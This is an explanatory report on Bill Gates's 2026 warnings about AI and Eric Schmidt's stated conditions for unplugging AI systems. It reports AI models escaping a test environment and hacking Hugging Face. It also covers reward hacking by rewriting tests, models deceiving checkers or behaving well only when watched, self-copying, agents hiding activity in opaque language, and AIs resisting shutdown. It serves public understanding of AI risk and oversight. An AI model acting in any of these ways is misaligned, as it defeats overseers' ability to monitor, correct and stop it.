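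Delaying useful tools by a year would eventually lose about one year of their full benefit, even if the rollout were slow. Nigeria alone has around 30,000 primary health centres, according to *IyàwóBench*, so the tools would take years to reach them all, and a late start would push back every stage. The loss would be smaller if child deaths fell in the meantime for other reasons.

Funding for existing treatments may matter more than when AI arrives. Gates warned in his January letter that a 20% fall in health funding could lead to 12 million more child deaths by 2045. That is about 600,000 a year, two and a half times as many as the imaginary AI tools would prevent.

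### Do these benefits need more powerful AI?

The calculation also assumes that a delay would hold up the tools that clinics need, which may not be true. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which newer models overtook long ago. If every laboratory stopped training more powerful systems tomorrow, Penda could keep using its tool and other clinics could adopt it, as long as somebody kept the model running.

Many of the obstacles in these studies had little to do with the model's intelligence. Penda's clinicians made no changes in response to the first version's advice in 62% of the reviewed cases. Korom and colleagues found that when Penda introduced the second version, slow responses at first kept the advice from arriving in time, and staff acted on more of the serious warnings only after coaching and feedback. Fixing either problem would not require superintelligence, and even a better model would not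 give patients drugs that the clinic can't afford.

But today's tools may not be good enough. When Abaluck and colleagues also gave the AI the symptoms the doctors had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. A better model might have closed more of it. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and make fewer dangerous mistakes. Gates also hopes that AI will speed up research into new treatments, where a more capable system could save people whom no clinic can help now.

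A system can be much better at medicine without being superintelligent. A long pause on all new models would probably lead to more deaths in poor countries. A limit only on systems approaching superintelligence would lead to far fewer in the near term, though it could delay some cures. That limit would be hard to define, because AI Consult uses a general-purpose model with medical instructions, and improving such a model's reasoning may help hackers as much as nurses.

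Gates wants governments to design his proposed tax on AI and robots so that it doesn't hold back uses that make health care and education more affordable.

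## Why did Gates say in August 2026 that AI may do more harm than good?

In August 2026 Gates told Axios that "on the current course and speed" there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" from AI. The interview was one of several he gave to accompany *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), an essay of nearly 6,000 words that he published on his website on 26 August under the headline "The turbulent AI era is here". He was much more hopeful about the poorest countries than about the world as a whole, and still expected AI to do more good than harm there, GeekWire reports.

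Gates's words about course and speed make this a forecast of what will happen if nothing changes. He told GeekWire much the same: "If we don't step up, the negatives will substantially outweigh the positives." He didn't estimate how likely people are to step up, or explain how he weighs a lost career in Ohio against a child saved in Rwanda. Since he expects the poorest countries to gain, most of the net harm he fears must come from job losses, which he thinks will hit rich countries first, and from disasters that could affect everyone.

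### Why did he speak out then?

Gates had already become more cautious by January, when he called his annual letter "Optimism with Footnotes", as Fortune reported. He told Weise that he went further in August because AI had improved far more than he expected and because the industry had ignored milestones that it once said would call for more caution.

AI's improvement in programming, the subject Gates says he knows best, shook him most. He looked closely at Claude Code this year and concluded that such tools were "in a meaningful sense better than I am". His shock is good evidence about programming but weaker evidence about other work. A computer can check whether a program works by running it, so developers can train a model on huge numbers of reliably marked attempts. It is much harder to mark a nurse's bedside manner or a lawyer's judgement.

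Gates said people in AI used to describe five milestones at which the industry would stop and think. AI would make it easier to build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack, people would become emotionally dependent on machines, many jobs would disappear, and developers would lose control of the technology. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he told GeekWire.

Gates has a point about control. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gates had expected such problems to be many years away. The threshold for jobs is more doubtful, because there is little sign yet of mass unemployment.

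Writing the essay also changed Gates's mind. He told GeekWire that he became more worried the more he wrote, and that he found it very unnatural to think of innovation as a possible net negative.

### Why does he think earlier transitions are a poor guide?

Gates has dropped his 2023 comparison with the personal computer, partly because PCs took 20 years to change working life significantly, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*. Others compare AI to the move from farms to offices. Gates rejects that too, and his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

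1. The move from farms to offices took several generations.
2. It created new jobs that needed human thought, which no machine could supply.
3. AI can supply it, and robots will eventually do physical work as well as people can.
4. AI is spreading through the whole economy at once, so other industries may not be hiring.
5. Competition speeds up the change. Once one company has used AI to cut its prices, its rivals have to follow or lose their customers.
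6. Without intervention, there will therefore be far fewer jobs than there are today.

The argument depends on the third step. Economists often reply to fears of automation that cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things, which creates jobs making those things. But AI might do those jobs too. In Gates's example, a robot that costs $10 an hour replaces a worker who earns $20. If a similar robot could also do the new jobs, no employer would pay a person much more than $10 an hour to do them. People might therefore still have work but earn half as much.

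How soon that happens depends on how reliable AI becomes. Gates expects the biggest change when AI can do a job with almost no errors, because companies will then no longer need people to supervise it. He thinks AI will disrupt law, medicine, customer service, software and manufacturing within about a decade, according to TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026). He expects robots to compete for work in construction and hospitality by the end of this decade.

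Gates compares the loss of jobs to AI with the Great Depression, when American unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and stayed above 10% for most of the following decade. He concedes that AI may not push unemployment that high. But the jobs lost in the Depression returned when demand and investment recovered, and he doesn't expect jobs lost to AI to come back in the same way. He worries about communities as well as incomes, and cites research linking factory closures in parts of the United States to more deaths from opioid overdoses.

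The evidence so far supports a milder version of Gates's claim. In an article for GeekWire, Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, cites Stanford researchers who studied Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment in this group is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work, up from a gap of 15% a year earlier. The researchers see no widespread displacement across the economy, and unemployment was 4.1% in July.

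AI may not explain the whole gap, because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. But those cuts don't explain as easily why the gap has kept growing. Anil Gupta, a business professor, argues in *Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job-Loss Warnings* (University of Maryland's Smith School, 2026) that hiring and entry-level data show no disruption yet. If displacement does grow, he would prefer a four-day week to Gates's remedies. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) consider the outlook uncertain enough that governments should prepare for a wide range of outcomes, for example by testing insurance that tops up the pay of people who have to take worse jobs.

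Gates is much surer than any of them. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he said he would stake his reputation on AI being very bad for the job market. The data on young workers make his prediction look more plausible than it would have a few years ago, but they can't show how machines that don't exist yet will affect jobs.

### Criminals, governments and artificial friends

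The second risk in the essay is that AI will help people do harm on purpose. Gates points out that instructions for making bombs and computer viruses were online long before today's AI. But AI also helps people carry them out, so criminals with little skill can attack individuals, companies or governments. In 2023 he argued that AI would help both attackers and defenders. He now reports that the best security experts he knows are alarmed, because attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can fix the flaws in their systems. According to TechCentral.ie, he is especially worried about hospitals, banks, water systems and power grids.

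The same difficulty is worse in biology, where AI that helps design drugs and vaccines can also help design a disease. As quoted by Pringle, "the positive capabilities are hard to separate from the dangerous ones." *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gates went further a month later, telling Ezra Klein of the New York Times that AI could already enable a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions of people.

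Gates also worries about how governments will use AI. He fears autonomous weapons, and he fears that AI will make it cheaper to watch people and manipulate public opinion. This complicates his remedies, since he wants the same governments to take charge of the transition.

The third risk is that AI will replace human relationships, especially for children. Gates worked hard to make friends as a boy, and he doubts he would have bothered if he had had an AI companion. "They are always available and never get mad at you," he wrote, so children might depend on them and never learn to deal with people who get angry.

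AI companions could also help people who have nobody else. Etzioni describes an 85-year-old woman who lives alone and whose companion talks to her about eight times a day and prompts her to drink water and keep moving. He discloses that he sits on the board of the company that makes it. But Gates is mostly concerned with the young, and he can point to governments that have already acted to protect them. Australia, Britain and Norway are introducing measures to protect children online. China goes further and forbids companies to offer minors virtual relatives or romantic partners.

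### New institutions and compulsory checks

Gates's first priority is to build institutions that can handle AI's effects together. He argues that a labour ministry may understand the job market but not the security risks, and a competition regulator may know little about children. He wants each country to have a body that can set priorities across departments. He also wants an international organisation that borrows from nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. To show the scale of the task, he notes that the United States carried out its biggest government reorganisation since the Second World War after the attacks of 11 September 2001, solely to improve national security.

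Etzioni sees a contradiction between Gates's statements that the new institutions will take years to build and that there is no time to move slowly. Etzioni would use existing agencies. For example, the Food and Drug Administration can already rule on AI that diagnoses patients, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue fraud. He is right about the next year or two, but neither agency has the authority to inspect AI developers in other countries. Etzioni accepts that somebody should work on the missing institutions in the meantime, so he and Gates disagree more about what to do first than about what to build.

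Gates made his most specific proposal in the interviews: governments should require monitoring of any AI model that can design new molecules, because somebody could use it to create a disease. The rule would cover both free and paid models, and it would have to stop a company from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. He told Weise that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of such systems.

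In a September interview that Osmonbekov reports, Gates added that a kill switch would not be enough and that authorities also need records of how people use these models. This makes sense for cases of misuse, because a model that helps a terrorist is doing what its user asked, and nobody would know to switch it off unless somebody was monitoring how people used it.

Free models are the weak point, because no company can record what people do with copies on their own computers. A rule that covered them would have to stop developers from publishing models with this ability, and it couldn't recall copies that people already have. Governments could add a second check at the companies that make DNA to order, since a design can't harm anyone until someone builds it.

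American policy in 2026 is far from what Gates wants. In a June executive order, President Trump asked companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, but ruled out turning the programme into a licensing requirement. Gates asked GeekWire what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he said. The administration has also pressed for light regulation abroad and secured an agreement on it among the G20, the group of major economies, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

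The White House doesn't seem to have answered the essay directly, but Trump has largely dismissed worries about AI as fearmongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has described the panic as a political ploy by major players, though he was not talking about Gates (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Big companies may well favour rules that smaller rivals can't afford, but their motives don't affect whether a model can help to make a pathogen.

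Bolt (2026), in *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths*, a commentary for the conservative site Townhall, makes a better argument, that a free and competitive AI market is the best defence. Competition probably would produce better security software, because customers pay for it. But it gives a company much less reason to monitor its own users, since monitoring costs money and mostly protects people who aren't its customers.

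### Keeping some jobs for people

Gates's most unusual idea is "Human Reserved", his name for work that machines could do but society decides to leave to people. The National (2026) quotes his prediction that "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do". He compares it to a nature reserve, where a country could build roads but chooses not to. He got the idea partly from watching the carers who looked after his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020. In another example, he sees no technical reason why a robot couldn't tell a patient they have an incurable disease, "yet it shouldn't".

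Gates described to Axios two ways of reserving jobs for people. Some jobs, such as childcare and jury service, would be reserved permanently. Others would be protected temporarily because the people in them, such as late-career factory workers, can't realistically start again. He wouldn't ban AI in health care and education, where staff could use it to do their work better.

Etzioni accepts the first form and rejects the second. He argues that protecting a job because its holder has nowhere else to go makes the service more expensive and saves the job only for a while. He also doubts that there are enough people to do the work reserved for them. The median pay of Americans who look after people at home is $34,900 a year, and official projections are for about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. If only people may do this work and there are too few of them, the richest families will get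 the carers. He would rather pay aides more and use machines for the hours that nobody covers. His objection would be much weaker if AI put as many people out of work as Gates expects, because more of them would then want jobs as carers.

Trade also limits the idea, as Gates acknowledges. If one country keeps its factory jobs for people and another automates, the second can sell the same goods for less, and the first would need tariffs or subsidies to keep its factories open. Nobody can import a carer's visit or a jury's verdict in the same way, so reserving jobs for people suits work done face to face.

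Gates has tried to calculate, with Claude, how many jobs a country could reserve for people rather than machines. The most he could reach was 40%, "in a very extreme form" that included shorter working days and earlier retirement to share out the work.

### Taxing robots and tokens

The essay's third proposal is to tax robots and AI tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for usage. American employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually deduct the cost of a robot immediately, so Gates argues that the tax system encourages them to replace people. The new taxes would fund retraining and a stronger safety net at a time when governments collect less income tax.

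Taxing a robot's work as much as a person's wouldn't save many jobs. An American employer pays 7.65% in Social Security and Medicare taxes on most wages, or about $1.53 on a $20 hourly wage. If a company also had to pay $1.53 for each hour its robot worked, the robot in Gates's example would cost $11.53 an hour, compared with $21.53 for the person. Gates himself wrote that the tax would slow the rush away from human labour only "a little", so its main value would be the revenue.

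Economists objected to the robot tax when Gates first suggested it in 2017. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called it "protectionism against progress", and Robert Seamans of New York University warned that it would discourage investment and slow growth. Seamans added that some robots help workers produce more, and that taxing those could reduce hiring and wage growth. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) reports these criticisms and Gates's reply that the critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society. Gates thinks AI will make countries rich enough to "afford a little inefficiency". Seamans based his view on the data available in 2017, so it may not apply to machines that replace far more workers than they help.

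Etzioni readily supports the robot tax, but he compares a token tax to a tax on keystrokes because it measures effort rather than job losses. A class learning calculus with an AI tutor might use more tokens than a model that replaces 40 call-centre staff. Gates wants to spare education and medicine. That would be hard if the tax depended on what each token was for, but easier if schools and clinics were exempt as customers.

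Etzioni also objects that prices are falling. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's main model in 2022, cost $20 in November of that year and seven cents by October 2024. This would be a problem for a fixed tax, because a charge of $1 per million tokens would have added 5% to the price in 2022 but made the same service about 15 times as expensive two years later. A tax set as a percentage of the price would avoid this, and its revenue would fall only if total spending on AI fell.

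Etzioni also thinks the tax would push customers towards Chinese models or towards software on their own computers. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, proposes a charge at the point of sale, so that a country could tax a foreign model sold to its residents just as it taxes a domestic one. That deals with part of the problem, but a company that runs a free model on its own machines would still avoid the tax because it buys no tokens.

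The proposal has some political support. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a token tax bill in August, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*. Opposition began before Gates published. In June, Bunn and Muresiano (2026) of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, argued in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong* that the tax code doesn't need an "apocalypse clause". Gates told Axios that he was asking for a bigger change to the tax system than any in his lifetime, at a time when politics was more polarised than ever.

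### Would Gates slow AI down?

Gates wrote that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI advances globally, but that he doesn't think anyone will produce one. In a passage that Hutchinson quotes, he explained that geopolitical and economic incentives "are pushing too hard to go full speed ahead". The taxes and reserved jobs he proposes would mainly slow the use of AI in workplaces, and laboratories could keep building better models.

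Gates's view on slowing AI down has changed less than it seems. When he rejected a pause in 2023, he told ABC News that "if you just pause the good guys" and nobody else, "you're probably hurting yourself". That objection wouldn't apply to a global slowdown, which would bind everyone. But he would now welcome the delay because he wants time to prepare, whereas in 2023 he mostly wanted the benefits sooner.

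Gates is pessimistic about a slowdown, yet he hopes for an international organisation, which he admits would need some cooperation between the United States and China. If the two can't agree to slow down, it isn't obvious why they would agree to inspections. Inspections would probably be easier to accept because they require less of each country. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed inspections to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while competing fiercely with each other, and neither Washington nor Beijing gains if a terrorist group can make a pathogen.

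### How much of "manageable" survives?

Gates still thinks people could get through the transition with more gained than lost, but he has given up much of the argument he made for this in 2023. He reasoned then that AI's dangers resembled earlier ones and that AI would help to fight them. He now says the threat to jobs is unlike earlier ones, and he thinks attackers are ahead in cybersecurity. He cites nuclear inspections and aviation rules as models for institutions that nobody has built for AI, whereas in 2023 he used similar examples as reasons to expect success.

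The word fits children's use of AI companions best, because the harm builds up gradually and some governments have already passed rules, which they can tighten if the rules fail. It fits engineered pathogens only conditionally. Gates has described a mechanism that might work for models that companies run on their own servers, but no government has adopted it, and it would do little about free models already in circulation.

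Gates expects heavy job losses. He can't see a way to reserve more than 40% of jobs for people, and the tax he proposes would slow the change only slightly. Governments could replace lost wages with benefits, which might keep the financial damage tolerable, but Gates thinks people also need work for dignity and company. He told GeekWire that he expects capable robots in "only a couple of years", and he expects institutions to take longer than that to adapt.

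## Does Gates think AI could end humanity?

Gates thinks AI could kill a large part of humanity, but he doesn't seem to have predicted that it will kill everyone. He has worried about superintelligence since at least 2015, though for most of that time he thought it was far off. In recent years he has feared what people will do with AI more than what AI might do by itself.

### A worry for later

In a Reddit Q&A on 28 January 2015, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates replied, in an answer reproduced in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. He expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it well. A few decades after that, he thought, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He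 agreed with Elon Musk and wrote that he didn't "understand why some people are not concerned".

Musk had called AI humanity's biggest existential threat three months earlier. By siding with him, Gates took the possibility of extinction seriously, although he didn't use the word.

That March, at the Boao Forum in China, Gates recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that a machine far more intelligent than people would be dangerous even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. It would have a reason to take resources and stop people from switching it off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal.

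In another Reddit session in March 2016, Gates said he shared the concerns of Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. But this time he described a different danger, that a few people might control an extremely intelligent system and gain too much power. Hutt (2016) covered the session for the World Economic Forum in *Bill Gates on Reddit*.

In March 2023, Gates still listed Bostrom's book among three that had shaped his thinking. "Superintelligent AIs are in our future," he wrote in the essay that SHRM reprinted. His view had changed little in eight years, and he was still vague about when superintelligence would arrive.

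### What did Gates sign in May 2023?

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

More than 350 people had signed by the time it came out, including Gates, Bengio and Bengio's fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The heads of the three leading laboratories also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Schmidt doesn't appear to have signed, although he had called AI an existential risk earlier that month.

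Signing committed Gates to very little. The center kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about almost everything else could support it. A signatory accepts that AI could cause human extinction, that the chance is high enough to be worth reducing, and that the world should take it about as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% can both sign it. It also doesn't specify a cause, so one signatory may fear a superintelligence that nobody can stop while another fears a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus.

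Six weeks later, Gates called AI's risks manageable. That is consistent with the statement, since there would be little point in asking the world to mitigate a risk that nothing could reduce. Similarly, doctors treat high blood pressure as a priority partly because they have drugs that lower it. People also already manage the two risks that the statement compares with AI, pandemics and nuclear war, though imperfectly, through vaccines, disease surveillance and arms control treaties.

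Gates did not contradict himself, because by "manageable" he did not mean that the risk was negligible or that people were certain to deal with it. But he had just called preventing extinction a global priority, so it was odd that he wrote a long essay about AI's risks and spent only a few lines on the one most likely to cause it.

### Good guys and bad guys

In January 2024 Gates interviewed Altman for his own podcast. He said he was less concerned than others about an AI system taking control, and that he was glad other people were working on the problem. He was more puzzled about what people would do with their lives if machines did everything better.

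He was more worried about people who would use AI to do harm. In an interview on the British podcast *Leading*, covered by PC Gamer, he said the key thing was that "the good guys have better AIs than the bad guys".

This rule is sensible for cybersecurity but works less well in biology, because a new virus can spread around the world in weeks, while even a vaccine designed in a day has to be tested and manufactured. It doesn't work at all against loss of control, where the danger is that the most capable AI will escape from its makers, even if they are the good guys.

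When Gates reviewed *The Coming Wave* in late 2024, he named losing control of AI as one of his three main risks. In his January 2026 letter, however, the danger he compared to a natural pandemic was bioterrorism using open-source AI.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, released a much stronger statement. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again. So did people with very different politics, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

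Gates, Schmidt, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei do not appear to have signed. Someone who signed the 2023 statement could decline to sign this one without having changed their mind, because this one asks for a specific policy. They might think superintelligence could kill everyone and still oppose a ban because they expect some countries to ignore it.

Gates seems close to that position. He has said he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but he doesn't expect one. In an October 2026 interview with the podcast *Decoder*, translated in Huxiu's *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026), he argued that nobody can verify that every country is slowing down, so governments should require safety reviews of powerful models instead. The lack of his signature is therefore poor evidence that he thinks superintelligence is safe.

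### "A billion deaths"

In a taped interview for NBC's *Meet the Press*, broadcast on 27 September 2026, Gates told Kristen Welker that AI is "certainly powerful enough" to lead to events that "cause a billion deaths". He said it would be "pretty hard to get to 100%", but that no weapon had ever matched the latest AI tools in the hands of people with ill intent.

NBC released these words two days early, and journalists disagreed about what they meant. Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, wrote in Axios that Gates could see a future in which AI wipes out humanity. A day later, The News International published *AI won’t wipe out humanity, Bill Gates says* (2026). Both went further than Gates, who said that killing everyone would be hard but did not predict that it would happen or rule it out.

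A billion people are about 12% of the world's population. Such a disaster would easily count as an existential risk under Schmidt's broad 2023 definition. Bostrom uses the term for events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, so the disaster would meet his definition only if the survivors could not rebuild.

Two days after the broadcast, the New York Times published Gates's interview with Ezra Klein, in which he explained how so many people might die. He said AI could help a small group design a pathogen "worse than smallpox", which used to take the resources of a state. "This makes nuclear weapons look like nothing," he added, according to Osmonbekov. Constantin (2026) reports in *'The most dangerous thing'* that Gates claims AI crossed the danger thresholds for biological and cyber attacks early in 2026.

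Gates described what an attack could do but didn't estimate how likely one is. A terrorist would still have to make the pathogen and release it without being caught, and few groups have ever wanted to kill people indiscriminately on that scale. But the risk depends heavily on how many people could do it. If one person in 100 million would start such a pandemic given the chance, there would almost certainly be no such person among 1,000 capable scientists, but about ten among a billion people with a capable model.

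### How hard is it to kill everyone?

Gates is probably right that a pathogen would be unlikely to kill everyone. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa kept ships away and nobody there died of the disease. Nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. A virus can't seek out people who isolate themselves, and for almost any disease, some people have natural resistance.

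A determined attacker could release several pathogens at once, and some survivors would starve if farms and power stations stopped working. But killing everyone would still be much harder than killing a billion people, because the last 1% of humanity is about 83 million people, many of whom live far from any city.

Loss of control is different because an AI system could adapt. If it had a reason to get rid of people, and the machines to do it, it could look for survivors and try another method when the first failed. So the difficulty of killing 100% of people is much less reassuring about the superintelligence that worried Gates in 2015 than about terrorists.

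Gates is also calm about loss of control because he thinks it is not an immediate danger. He told NBC that AI isn't running millions of robots, so if it turned out to be too dangerous, people could still switch off its main computers. The Jerusalem Post's *AI could 'kill billions' if used by bad actors, Bill Gates warns* quotes him as seeing "no current risk of these AIs getting completely out of control".

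But on Gates's forecasts, both of the things that now keep people in charge are temporary. In the same interview, he said AI was already smarter than people in many respects and would be "insanely smarter than we are" over the next several years. He also expects capable robots soon, though it would take longer to build millions of them and let AI run them.

Switching off the main computers also works only if the AI is still on them. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, though they didn't get beyond human reach. Gates's September remark is consistent with his August warning about loss of control only because of the word "completely".

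### One remedy for two dangers

Gates told NBC that the monitoring he wants for detecting misuse would also show whether an AI system was misbehaving on its own. If he is right, it matters less which danger he puts first. The records that help police trace a terrorist would also help engineers spot a model copying itself to another machine.

However, monitoring is harder when the threat comes from the model itself. Somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a virus has to reveal at least part of what they want. A model that has learned to deceive might behave well when it predicts that it will be checked, and a model far more intelligent than its inspectors might do harm that they don't recognise in the records.

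Gates seems to understand this problem well. Huxiu reports that in the *Decoder* interview he blamed it on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The reward can't include every rule people take for granted, and the model may break any rule the developers leave out. For example, a programming model rewarded for passing tests may learn to rewrite the tests. Gates said a model could similarly learn to deceive people or try to leave its test environment, without being conscious.

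Gates thinks the most practical safeguard is a separate layer of software that checks what the model does against fixed rules. Such rules are most useful for simple prohibitions, such as keeping a model off the internet, and much less useful against behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit. The rewards used in reinforcement learning also fail when they don't account for behaviour nobody anticipated. In the longer run, he wants alternatives to reinforcement learning and better ways to look inside models.

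### Did he change his mind, or only his emphasis?

Gates has changed his mind about timing. In 2015 he expected machines to do many people's jobs a few decades before they became intelligent enough to be a threat. He now expects both within years. That makes the problem much harder to manage, because he had been counting on those decades to solve it.

He has also changed his mind about misuse. In 2023 he thought the effort to control nuclear weapons was an encouraging precedent for AI, and Pringle quoted his view that the outlook was "not as grim as some people think". He now thinks AI is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

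Most of the remaining variation is a change of emphasis. He has treated superintelligence as a real danger since 2015, and he didn't withdraw that view when he wrote about deepfakes and jobs in 2023. The settings also explain some of the variation, since the Reddit user asked him about an existential threat, whereas he chose the subjects of his essays.

It is harder to tell whether he thinks extinction has become more likely. He told *Decoder* that he was no doomsayer, but also that AI was the most dangerous technology people had ever invented. He doesn't seem to have ever published a probability of extinction, so his estimate could have risen since 2015 without the public knowing.

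## When does Schmidt say an AI system should be unplugged?

Gates is somewhat reassured that people could still switch off AI's main computers. Schmidt has tried at least four times, in talks and interviews, to describe when they should do it, and his wording has varied each time. Most versions concern agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own instead of only answering questions.

### Four versions of the advice

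In a talk at Harvard, "Our AI Future: Hopes and Hurdles Ahead", Schmidt predicted that some years after AGI arrives, computers will start talking to each other, probably in a language people can't understand, and that their collective intelligence will then rise very fast. "We're going to unplug them all," he said. Nikola, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, posted the passage without dating the talk. To illustrate the danger, Schmidt described a computer that somebody tells to learn everything. It learns that it needs electricity, decides that it needs more, and hacks into a hospital to take it. He said most people in the industry who had thought about recursive self-improvement expected "a very serious regulatory response" once it began.

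He was more tentative in Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview published on 21 May 2024. He expected millions of agents to be working together within five years, and said some people thought they would develop their own language. "What should we do? Pull the plug? Literally unplug the computer?" he asked. When agents communicate and act in ways that people don't understand, he said, "that's the limit, in my view." He also described recursive self-improvement as a future threat that nobody yet understood, but didn't give it as a reason to switch anything off.

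On ABC News on 15 December 2024, Schmidt cited self-improvement and did not mention a private language: "When the system can self-improve, we need to seriously think about unplugging it." The interviewer, George Stephanopoulos, asked whether such a system could resist being unplugged. Schmidt spoke of having somebody's hand on the plug, then moved on to the benefits of AI without explaining how that person would overcome the system's resistance.

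Schmidt gave his longest list on 11 April 2025, when Bilawal Sidhu interviewed him at the TED conference. Bengio had argued there that laboratories should stop developing agents that act on their own. Schmidt called Bengio's concerns "very legitimate" but rejected the remedy. According to the transcript in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI and Future*, he asked the audience to imagine that they were agents working in English and that one of them decided a new computer language would be more efficient. "The correct answer is unplug you, right?" he said, because nobody watching would know what that agent was doing. He then gave three more reasons to unplug a system: recursive self-improvement "which you can't control", direct access to weapons, and systems copying themselves without permission. He attributed these to "the industry" but didn't name a company or document that had adopted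 them.

Some of these remarks have since reappeared as news. On 21 September 2026, Dnevnik.ba's *Bivši šef Google* (2026), a Bosnian story based on a Times of India report, presented "unplug it" as Schmidt's direct answer to a question about AI that people can no longer understand, alongside warnings from AI researchers that month. But the story's other details, including the thousand-step recipes and the agent that studies chemistry, closely match the 2024 Noema interview, so the quotation is probably more than two years old. The date matters because Schmidt said the change would come within five years. That means by 2029 if counted from May 2024, but readers of the 2026 story would assume 2031.

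| Trigger | Harvard talk (undated) | Noema, May 2024 | ABC, December 2024 | TED, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | Yes | Mentioned only as a threat | Yes | Yes, if people can't control it |
| Agents using language people can't follow | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct access to weapons | No | Mentioned only as a threat | No | Yes |
| Copying itself without permission | No | No | No | Yes |

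Self-improvement and incomprehensible language each appear as triggers in three of the four versions, but the wording on self-improvement changes. On ABC, Schmidt treated the ability to self-improve as enough reason to think about unplugging a system. Four months later, the self-improvement also had to be out of control, a much stricter condition. A company could let its AI design one successor after another and still say, perhaps sincerely, that it had the process under control.

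### Could anyone tell that a trigger had been met?

Recursive self-improvement is hard to spot because it has no obvious starting point. If AI designed a third of a laboratory's experiments in January, two thirds in June and nearly all by December, nobody could name the day self-improvement began. Schmidt made a similar point about agents in general, telling Noema that there wouldn't be one day when people realised what had happened. The laboratory could track those proportions, but outsiders would have to rely on what it published. The laboratory would also be reluctant to treat the result as an emergency, because Anthropic, OpenAI and others are racing to automate AI research (Booth, 2026, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*).

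At TED, Schmidt defined recursive self-improvement as a computer that is "off learning, and you don't know what it's learning". Taken literally, that already applies to ordinary training, because developers choose the data but can't list everything a model has learned from it. Schmidt gave a reason for this when he told Noema that people can put all their old questions to a new model, but they won't think to ask about something it has discovered for itself.

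Agents' messages are easier to check, provided that someone keeps and reads them. But it is hard to decide what counts as incomprehensible. Computers have always exchanged data in formats that look like gibberish but that engineers can decode. Agents could also write good English that omits or disguises what they are doing. Schmidt's underlying requirement seems to be that people can observe agents and trace where their outputs came from, and agents could fail to meet it without using a strange language.

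Access to weapons is the clearest condition, because somebody normally has to connect an AI system to a missile or a drone. Schmidt cited Pentagon Directive 3000.09 as a rule that keeps weapons under meaningful human control, but the directive's wording is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives commanders more discretion. The condition is less clear for software. An AI system that can break into computers arguably has a weapon without anyone connecting it to one, and Schmidt didn't say whether that counts.

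A company can also watch for self-copying, because a large model's files take up a lot of space and moving them leaves traces. But by the time the company notices, it may be too late for switching off the original to help.

### Whose hand is on the plug?

Schmidt has never said who should decide when to unplug a system. He told ABC that people like him should not make these decisions alone, and that governments weren't yet doing what they needed to but would, because they would have to. At TED, he attributed the criteria to the industry. He told Noema that the best inspectors in the West would be private companies set up for the purpose, since they could hire the right people.

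He has also explained why the companies might not act. On ABC, he worried that fierce competition would lead one of them to skip its safety tests and release something harmful. When Stephanopoulos asked how anyone would know, Schmidt replied, "Well, we'll discover it after it occurs."

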